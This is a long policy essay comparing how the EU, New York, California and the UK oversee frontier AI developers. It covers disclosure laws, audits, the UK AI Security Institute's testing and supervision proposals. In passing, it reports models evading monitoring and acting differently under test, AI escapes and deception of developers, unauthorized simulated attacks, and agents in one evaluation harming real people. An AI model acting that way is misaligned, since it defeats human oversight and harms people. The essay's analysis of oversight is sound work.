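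The exemption also may not last for any one model, because a company must document its testing once it releases the model, and the Office can then ask what happened in earlier tests. But a developer could keep its most capable model for internal research and never sell it. New York will at least receive quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. On this point, EU officials may get less information than New York's, despite having much stronger powers.

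### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short, so developers rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the details. The Code is voluntary, and companies can show compliance with the Act by following it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send more questions to companies that do not sign.

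Much of the Code works like the management-based rules that Coglianese and Lazer described. A developer must say how it will identify and control systemic risks, and then follow that plan. For example, the Code requires companies to justify how much risk they consider acceptable at each level, but leaves them room to decide what counts as an adequate justification.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the companies therefore still define the standards by which the Office judges them. Her examples come mostly from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI scored the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. The company also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model because it regarded the model's underlying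 alignment as the main safeguard.

Counting refusals as successes is cautious because it makes a model look more dangerous. OpenAI's monitoring decision better supports her argument. The company decided for itself how much visibility it could lose before a release became unsafe, and no public rule sets a limit to compare with its choice. Even with unlimited access to the model, officials could not learn from it where that limit should be.

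Delescluse has said that the Commission can make companies use state-of-the-art methods for assessing models and their risks. That would help against a developer that used a test other companies had abandoned. It would help less if the leading developers all used the same weak test, or if they employed most of the people who know what the state of the art is. The panel could give the Office a second opinion if its members had seen enough unpublished evidence to form one.

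Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a list of the points in a model's development where companies make such judgments, and require the companies to explain each decision. Officials could then compare developers and question the ones that stand out. This is more realistic than asking 37 people to write fixed safety limits for every risk, but those 37 people would have to read a great many explanations. Hungary has proposed the more direct approach of putting EU safety teams inside the labs.

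### Reviews and thresholds

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to review the law by set dates. By August 2, 2028, the Commission must evaluate whether the AI Office has sufficient powers and resources. By August 2, 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the Act as a whole, including whether the EU needs a separate enforcement agency. By August 2, 2031, it must assess how enforcement has worked. These reviews require the Commission to evaluate its own office, and no part of the Act expires if the results are bad.

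The Commission can change some technical details much sooner. Under Article 51, it can amend the threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, as algorithms and hardware improve. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a change. The Commission received this power for five years from August 2024, and the power renews automatically unless either the Parliament or the governments object.

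Unlike the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act, the Commission can lower the threshold as well as raise it. On its own initiative or after a qualified alert, it can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it. The Office would need good tests, and people who can interpret them, to show that a smaller model is just as dangerous.

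## California's move from an expert board to company disclosure

California's legislature has passed two bills to deal with the state's lack of knowledge about frontier AI. The first, SB 1047, would have created a board with seats for experts and given it a veto over new rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no board and allows almost no rulemaking. Under SB 53, companies write their own safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state is supposed to learn from what they disclose. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills.

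### The Board of Frontier Models

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, and could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

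The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), left the details to the state's Government Operations Agency and put a nine-member Board of Frontier Models over its work. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation:

- an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- an expert in AI safety
- an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure
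- a member of the AI industry
- a member of the open-source community, whose developers publish their work for others to use and modify

The speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics with AI expertise. The Senate Rules Committee would have filled the other two seats, which required no particular background.

New York's DIGIT office and the proposed Under Secretary have no comparable expertise requirement. The EU's scientific panel has one, but its members can only advise.

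The bill would have barred board members from holding a financial interest in any entity the board regulated and from taking instructions from anyone. This would have made the industry seat harder to fill. An engineer at OpenAI would presumably have had to give up their job and shares, so the seat might have gone to someone from a company that did not train frontier models. Members would have had less protection from politicians, because whoever appointed them could have removed them at any time.

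By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the agency would have issued regulations on the computing thresholds and on audits, as well as guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. The board would have had to approve each of these before it took effect. The board could not have written or amended a rule itself, though an agency that needs a board's approval will usually ask what the board wants. If the board had blocked the first new thresholds, the original ones would have stayed in force.

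The guidance was probably the most important of the three, because it could have explained what counted as an unreasonable risk. But the bill only required developers to "consider" it.

The bill also gave the board no access to companies' confidential safety information. Developers would have reported safety incidents to the Attorney General, who could also have demanded their unredacted safety protocols and audit reports. The board's weapons expert might have had to vote on guidance about biological risk after reading only the redacted protocols that companies published.

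### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), the governor agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wanted a law that was based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities and that could keep pace with the technology. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

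Newsom mentioned the board only when summarizing the bill and did not say what was wrong with the board. The omission is strange because the board and the yearly regulations were the bill's main way of keeping up with the technology. His point about small models was stronger. The agency could have changed the computing threshold with the board's approval, but the bill fixed the $100 million cost threshold and adjusted it only for inflation. Even if the board had become convinced that a $20 million model could help someone make a pathogen, it could not have brought that model under the law.

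In reply, Senator Scott Wiener said that some of the leading minds in AI had crafted the bill and that any suggestion it was not based on evidence was "patently absurd". But experts can identify a plausible danger without knowing how likely it is. Many of the risks in the bill were still hypothetical in 2024, so a board of specialists would have shared much of the governor's uncertainty.

### What SB 53 requires

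After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of researchers. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), proposed an approach called "trust but verify". Wiener was already sponsoring SB 53, and he expanded it to follow this approach, as he explained in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

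California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, what it does next, and how it manages risks from using its models internally, but the company chooses the content. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York later copied most of these duties.

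| State body | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services (OES) | Reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery; confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Pass incident reports to other officials; send lawmakers an anonymized yearly report on incidents; accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's |
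| Attorney General | Reports from employees who work on catastrophic risk | Sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation; send lawmakers an anonymized yearly report on what employees disclosed |
| Department of Technology | Views from academics, companies, the open-source community and government | Recommend changes to three definitions every year |

No state body can make rules about what a good framework contains. OES can issue regulations only to accept a federal incident-reporting standard.

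SB 53 reserves seats for AI experts only on a 14-member consortium that would plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The consortium's members would be unpaid, and it would start only if lawmakers funded it and dissolve after delivering its plan.

Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 to address its opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and a provision letting the Attorney General issue regulations. According to another California Legislature analysis, they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and replaced public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services.

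#### The yearly review of definitions

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider scientific developments, federal and international thresholds, and whether outsiders could check which companies the law covers. These reviews are meant to keep the law focused on the most advanced models as training methods change.

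The department cannot change a definition itself. Its report goes to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law. Under SB 1047, the agency and the board could have changed the computing thresholds by regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes SB 53 for lacking "updateability" and argues that a federal law should let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them.

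The required review also leaves out the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". The second definition determines which events companies must report to the state, and by the summer of 2026 it was the part of the law that most needed attention.

### The evidence dilemma

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, is the fullest defense of SB 53's approach. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in policies that don't work, but if lawmakers wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first.

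SB 53 requires companies to produce evidence before California decides what safety measures to require. It is an attempt to avoid both requiring an unreliable test and learning nothing. If the state had required every developer in 2025 to pass a particular test for dangerous biological knowledge, and researchers later found that models could recognize the test and behave differently, companies would still have had to spend money on it and officials might have trusted the results. If the state had done nothing, it would have known no more in 2026 than in 2025.

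Ziosi and colleagues accept that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so they would trust companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies would then verify those disclosures. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

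The Carnegie contributors do not think SB 53 is sufficient. They recommend that California strengthen the system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also want the state to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Sorting the reports depends on the expertise of the agency's staff. An emergency manager can rank wildfires by size and distance from houses, but ranking two reports of a model deceiving its developer requires understanding how the deception worked.

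This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but a weaker defense of the law California passed, because lawmakers removed the independent audits that would have done much of the verifying. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found no independent verification mechanism in SB 53. A whistleblower can still alert the state to a false statement, and the Attorney General can sue over it, but no official is required to check the companies' claims routinely.

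### Telling a good framework from a poor one

SB 53 greatly reduces what California officials need to know at the start. An official who has never tested a model can check that a framework covers all ten required subjects, but judging whether the framework would prevent a disaster is much harder.

For example, one company might promise that biologists will spend 200 hours trying to get dangerous help from each new model, with its safeguards switched off. Another might promise "appropriate testing by qualified staff". If the first stops after 150 hours, it has broken its framework and the Attorney General can sue. The second could stop after 20 hours and argue that it had complied. The law therefore gives companies a reason to make vague promises, and an official without technical training may not notice which ones are too vague to matter.

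Publishing the frameworks makes up for some of this. Academics, journalists and rival developers can read them too, and some of these readers know far more than anyone at OES. If they show that a company's test is useless, the company may be embarrassed into changing it. California gets some expert review without hiring the experts, but nobody is required to do the review, and companies can redact trade secrets and security details.

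Outsiders cannot help with the internal-use summaries, because only OES receives them. Like New York's DIGIT office, OES does not get the underlying test data. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often give the models they run internally fewer safeguards and more access to company systems. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but does not define "extensively".

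Even a worrying summary might not reach lawmakers. OES must review developers' incident reports, but the law does not expressly require it to review the summaries. The yearly report to the legislature covers incidents only, and the clause that lets OES share incident reports with other officials does not mention the summaries.

California's incident reporting has the same gap as New York's, because an escape that hurts nobody may not count. A state trying to gather evidence should want reports of such near misses. After the escapes and cyberattacks of 2026, Newsom asked his agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

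### Where the Carnegie report's contributors went

Ziosi and colleagues disclose in their notes that several people who worked on *Trust but Verify* have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also worked on the 2025 California report, moved from Carnegie to Anthropic, where he is chief global affairs officer. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, joined OpenAI. Michael Chen went from Oxford to OES, the agency that receives the companies' reports. Others moved to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization.

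A critic could see the start of regulatory capture here. Two people who helped develop an approach that trusts companies to manage their own risks now work for companies that benefit from it. Researchers who hope for such jobs may go easier on the industry without realizing it. The companies also gain people who know how officials and their advisers think.

The moves may also reflect how few people understand both AI and regulation. Someone who has spent a year on how the state should sort incident reports is an obvious hire for OES, and a company may comply better if its staff understand the law's purpose. The report advises more verification and incident reporting, which would mean more work and scrutiny for companies, so its advice does not look like a favor to the industry.

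Ball's June 2026 Hyperdimensional essay, *What Should Be Done*, fits both readings. In it, Ball complains that federal officials were restricting models without a clear standard and lacked technically expert staff. This argument was convenient for OpenAI, since the government had just held back its GPT-5.6. But Ball opens by saying that the essay does not represent OpenAI's views. He also calls the catastrophic risks serious and criticizes officials who treated state transparency laws as the bigger threat, a position he had held for nearly two years.

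It is impossible to tell from a job title which reading is right, but the two moves affect the state differently. Chen's adds to OES's knowledge, while California can no longer count on Cuéllar for independent advice about rules that affect Anthropic.

### A partial return to state standards

California has since started to restore the verification it removed from SB 53. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the state could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework". But neither law requires companies to use an auditor. Illinois had gone further that summer, becoming the first state to require yearly independent audits of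 frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

In November, the Government Operations Agency published recommendations that would bring back much of SB 1047. The state would set baseline standards for frontier developers and require independent testing throughout training, development and release, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The developer could challenge the order in court, but it would stay in force in the meantime.

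The agency consulted OES and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who helped invent the regulatory markets behind the FRONTIER Act's IVOs. One recommendation is that California consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them, which would address a weakness of that Act. Bauer-Kahan raised the same conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous of the evaluation nonprofit METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* also lists a proposal to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

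None of this is binding until the legislature acts. Lawmakers return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. If lawmakers adopt the whole plan, California will need people who can write safety standards, revoke the license of an auditor that lacks technical expertise, and decide within hours whether to shut down a model. The recommendations listed in CalMatters include a surcharge on audit fees to pay for CalCompute, but no money for technical staff at the agencies that would make these decisions.

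## The UK AI Security Institute: expertise without legal powers

To carry out its new recommendations, California would need people who can test frontier models and judge safety standards. The United Kingdom already employs more than 100 technical staff for this kind of work at its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before companies release them. But AISI cannot make a company hand over a model, report an accident or delay a launch.

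### Building a technical staff

The government created the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It changed the name in February 2025 to stress threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, though the work would stay the same, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

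The AI Security Institute recruited quickly from the start. Between October 2023 and February 2024, it took on 23 researchers and hired leaders from DeepMind and the University of Oxford. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to many of the companies it tests. The team has since roughly tripled. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to run OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI.

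The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year to spend and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It can pay above normal civil service rates but not as much as the companies, and many of its staff took a pay cut to join, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. In return, staff can publish their research, and they work on unreleased models from several rival developers, which no single company can offer.

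The column in Mint reports that AISI's staff talk privately of their worries about new models and that many want more government intervention. Strict non-disclosure agreements stop them from saying so in public. Their private views suggest that staff who came from the labs are not going easy on their old colleagues, which is a risk of hiring from the industry.

### What the testers have found

Companies get free expert testing from AISI. It looks for weaknesses and reports them to developers, who can then fix them before many people use the model, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Some of this testing starts long before a release. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From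 UK Pre-Release Testing*. More recently, AISI has attacked companies' internal monitoring of their own AI agents to see what gets past it.

By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its researchers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, but Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* notes that this could now take hours rather than minutes. A company's safety framework would not normally reveal such a trend, because it covers only that company's models and relies on its own tests.

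In May 2026, the AI Security Institute published results from tests on two simulated company networks, called The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Each model started with a foothold inside a network and had to plan and finish a long cyberattack by itself. A late version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but the results show that both could carry out the whole attack.

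The networks were easier targets than many real ones. The AI Security Institute explains that they had no human defenders or defensive software, and that a model faced no penalty for setting off an alert.

There is some evidence that AISI does not soften its findings about companies, even though it depends on their goodwill. In late September, when its access to new American models was in doubt, it published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. However, outsiders cannot know what findings AISI has left unpublished.

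AISI's own tests have also gone wrong, despite the skill of its researchers. In the summer of 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organizations without permission. The institute disclosed the incident, tightened its security and published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved that way.

The institute currently has influence with the government. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read parts of a letter from AISI to a committee of MPs. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes the letter's conclusion that AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which AISI called highly uncertain. Burnham also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. CAISI's staff had far less influence in June, but AISI's influence depends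 on the prime minister's willingness to listen.

### Access on other people's terms

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers voluntarily agreed to let governments test models before release. By 2024, Politico was reporting that the institute could not get access to some of the models, and Computer Weekly reported that a parliamentary committee had raised the problem.

A more serious failure came on September 1, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI first. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said only American organizations had the model.

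Politico then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed American official, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, said this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

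Britain regained the access through diplomacy. On October 12, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. The talks had lasted weeks and included a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Narayan warned that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

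AISI also has no say over what happens after a test. At a Commons hearing on October 13, de Zoete said that the institute does not certify, approve or reject models. It could not stop a company from releasing a model that the institute considered dangerous. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that Cat Little, the top official in the Cabinet Office, which now oversees AISI, confirmed that the whole regime is voluntary for now.

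OpenAI told the same hearing that it had scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. The company reasonably offered this as evidence that it takes safety seriously. But it set the standard, judged the model against it and made the decision itself. If it had chosen to release the model, British officials could only have objected.

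Other British regulators can't fill this gap. According to Computer Weekly, neither Ofcom, the communications regulator, nor the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can refuse or pre-approve new AI products.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which held the hearing, is a cross-party group of MPs chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, praises AISI's work and lists ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks.

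Half of the gaps concern information. The government has no legal right of access to models, and nobody has to verify companies' safety claims independently. Developers don't have to report incidents or produce evidence of safety before a release, and whistleblowers have too little protection. Four more gaps concern control over what companies do. Britain lacks adequate rules for training models and using them internally, has no power to restrict or halt a release, and has weak safeguards for models that nobody can recall once they are public. It is also unclear who is liable when AI causes harm.

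The government has also never defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable. AISI's scientists could estimate how likely a given harm is, but someone else has to decide how much risk the public should bear. The committee wants ministers to decide this because they answer to Parliament.

None of the ten gaps is a shortage of technical skill, although the committee warns that Britain will have to keep paying for that skill and renewing it. By contrast, the proposed FRONTIER Act would give an official most of the powers the institute lacks but no dedicated budget for technical staff.

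The MPs want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. It would create a new regulator, separate from AISI. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists the powers it would have:

- require independent checks of a developer's safety claims
- pause high-risk training and testing
- delay or prohibit a release
- suspend a service whose risks nobody can control

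A major change in a model's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. Developers would have to report near misses as well as incidents, which would cover many escapes that New York and California law may miss because nobody got hurt. The rules would apply during development, which would also avoid the EU's problem with models not yet on the market.

The government had not formally replied by early December, but its position was fairly clear. On December 6, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected forcing developers to accept testing. In Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he argues that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it made testing compulsory, and that having "no one to regulate" would be as bad as having no regulation. The day before, the head of the intelligence service MI6 had said that developers must allow independent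 testing.

Burnham has chosen to work through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027. He wants its members to agree that independent experts can check how developers manage their risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. In the meantime, he is asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help. His party went further in its 2024 manifesto, promising binding regulation of the companies that build the most powerful models, but the government has not yet introduced a bill.

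### Would legal powers cost AISI its access?

Reynolds's argument depends on AISI's relationship with the companies. De Zoete similarly told MPs that "trusted relationships" had enabled the institute to test so many important models. A developer may show an unfinished model to researchers who will help fix it, but hesitate if those researchers could use what they find to ban it. Some researchers might also prefer running experiments to building legal cases.

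The European Union's experience gives this argument some support. AISI received Mythos Preview in April 2026, while the European Commission still had no access to Mythos in May. AISI's usefulness seems to have secured more access than the prospect of regulation by the Commission. But the Commission's powers had not yet taken effect, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a company would do once refusing could bring a large fine.

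The September episode is awkward for Reynolds's argument. AISI was voluntary and had no enforcement powers, but its access was still interrupted at a foreign government's request. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, as concluding that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". The article also gives the counterargument that withholding one model may be a single decision and not a policy.

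A British law might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 either. Parliament could require a company to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 outside the United States. To get it, Britain would have had to threaten Anthropic's other business, and the company would have faced a British order that conflicted with an American request. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so Reynolds is right to worry that a company might sell its best models elsewhere.

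The law would have more force over models that companies want to sell in Britain, and those companies would have the most to lose by leaving. It would also cover developers that never volunteered. It would add less for Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, because AISI can already test those without permission, though only once it is too late to stop the release. It did so in July with Kimi K3, in a joint evaluation with CAISI.

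The companies are divided on whether safety rules should be mandatory. At the October hearing, Anthropic's representative said they should be, and OpenAI's wanted at least some binding requirements. Google DeepMind and Meta declined to support a mandatory framework. Since two of the developers that AISI works with most closely are asking for legal duties, such duties seem unlikely to end their cooperation. However, they might withdraw their support if a rule delayed one of their own products.

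There is little evidence on recruitment. The EU AI Office has lost people to AISI, but its hiring problems have causes other than its legal powers. Judging by the account in Mint, AISI's staff seem more likely to welcome stronger regulation than to resign over it, though it is unclear whether they would want to enforce the rules themselves.

### Separating the testers from the regulator

Some supporters of regulation want to give the powers to AISI. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) calls it well placed to become the regulator because of its technical expertise. The column in Mint argues that a government tester with authority would offer a clearer route from testing to enforcement. Giving AISI the powers would avoid hiring a second team from the same small pool of people, and the officials who order a company to stop would understand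 the reasons for the order.

But AISI would then have to defend its orders in court, and its researchers could spend much of their time preparing evidence for lawyers. It would also be judging its own conduct if another of its tests went out of control. It is not used to the scrutiny a regulator faces, either. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair complained to de Zoete that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

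Under the committee's plan, AISI would supply evidence, ministers would set the acceptable level of risk, and the new regulator would enforce it. The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

Separation is probably the better choice, as long as the regulator has some engineers of its own, though it would not need 100. If AISI reported that a model had broken into a simulated network in six of ten attempts, the regulator's staff would have to understand how the lack of defenders in the simulation affects what the result means, and respond when the developer's engineers disputed it. Without such staff, the regulator would either accept AISI's findings without question or ignore them, much as the Commerce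 Department seems to have made its June decision with little input from CAISI.

The hardest question is what AISI would have to tell the regulator. Suppose a developer shares an early model for joint research, and AISI finds that the model can evade the company's monitoring. If AISI must pass on everything it learns, developers will treat it as part of the regulator and may stop sharing early models. But the regulator, which has the power to act, won't learn of the danger from AISI if AISI is barred from passing on anything.

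One solution is to let AISI keep ordinary research findings confidential but require it to report an imminent and serious danger. The FRONTIER Act would place a similar duty on private verifiers. However, the results of tests that the law requires before a release would go to the regulator automatically. Developers would know in advance which rules applied to which work.

Parliament could also start with a smaller step, such as incident reporting. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says a frontier AI regulator may eventually be needed, but notes a debate about waiting because safety standards are still immature. It suggests ministers could hold interim powers in the meantime. Immature standards are a good reason to delay fixed limits on what a model may do, but a weak one to delay incident reporting. OpenAI's representative said incident reporting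 was the place to begin, and AISI already has staff who could understand the reports.

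## Supervisors and reviewers inside AI companies

If safety standards are still too immature to write into law, a regulator can spend its first few years learning how the companies work. Supporters of supervision want officials to monitor each frontier developer continuously, with wide access and discretion, and to write detailed rules once they know what to require. Bank regulators already work this way. Private reviewers have recently begun similar work inside AI companies, at their invitation, and the findings give an early idea of what officials could learn.

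### How supervision would work

Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes supervision as two powers combined. Supervisors can gather private information without opening a formal investigation, by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing employees at every level. They can also choose how to respond, for example by giving informal advice, asking for a change in practice, delaying a product or starting enforcement.

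Wills would begin with a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless the company submits to supervision. Developers would report regularly, and supervisors would ask for more information about anything that worried them. At first, supervisors would mostly spread good safety practices among developers. If they later found a serious risk, they could hold back a release, require changes to a model or revoke a license.

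With this approach, lawmakers don't have to predict which facts will matter. For example, New York's law doesn't require developers to report a theft of model weights that hurts nobody, but a supervisor who heard about one could ask what happened.

A supervisor can also learn one company very well. In 2014, the U.S. Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such teams read a bank's internal risk reports, some daily, and meet regularly with its managers to ask how they reached particular decisions. An official who had followed an AI company this closely for a year would probably notice if it quietly dropped a safety test. Companies also find it harder to prepare a misleading answer to an unexpected question than to a form they fill in every quarter. The officials don't necessarily need desks at the company. British bank supervisors mostly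 work from their own offices, although the U.S. nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants.

Supervising five AI developers at the Federal Reserve's 2014 staffing level would take 75 to 100 people, at least twice as many as the EU AI Office has in its safety unit. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. The study compared nine American auditing regimes and found that public bodies do more of the auditing where the risks are severe and uncertain, the information is sensitive, and checking a company's claims is expensive. It did not measure how well the auditing works.

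Wills accepts that supervision has drawbacks. Companies may not know what officials expect of them, and officials may use their discretion arbitrarily or defer too much to an industry that pays far better. Supervisors who hold AI companies' secrets would also attract hackers. The evaluation nonprofit METR, which tests models for several developers, has had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

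Because of these dangers, Wills's full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would allow supervision only where the goal is important enough to justify the discretion and no other form of regulation can achieve it. Wills concludes that frontier AI meets both conditions. The argument is most convincing for models that companies use internally, because outsiders have no product to examine and the risks can change between quarterly reports. It is weaker for duties such as publishing a safety framework, which a regulator can enforce without having anyone inside the company.

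### Who would do the watching

Hungary wants the EU to require evaluators inside frontier labs. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție*, which draws on a Politico report about an October 2026 paper, describes a team of pre-vetted, security-cleared independent evaluators who could anticipate incidents. The paper also proposes a network of national contact points to be used if a developer loses control of a model. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that labs would have to accept the evaluators. Martino Lena calls them EU safety teams, but it is unclear from these accounts whether they would be EU officials or outside experts.

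The plan would probably require a change to the AI Act, which gives the Commission no right to enter a developer's premises when it investigates a model. Most of the labs are in the United States. The EU could make companies accept evaluators as a condition of selling in Europe, but the White House might object to a European team inside an American lab. In September, it asked companies to keep new models from British testers. When EU ministers met on December 1, several called for an international agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

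Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in a September essay that the company would voluntarily embed outside evaluators. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly comparable to what its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can redact some material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of how its models are built.

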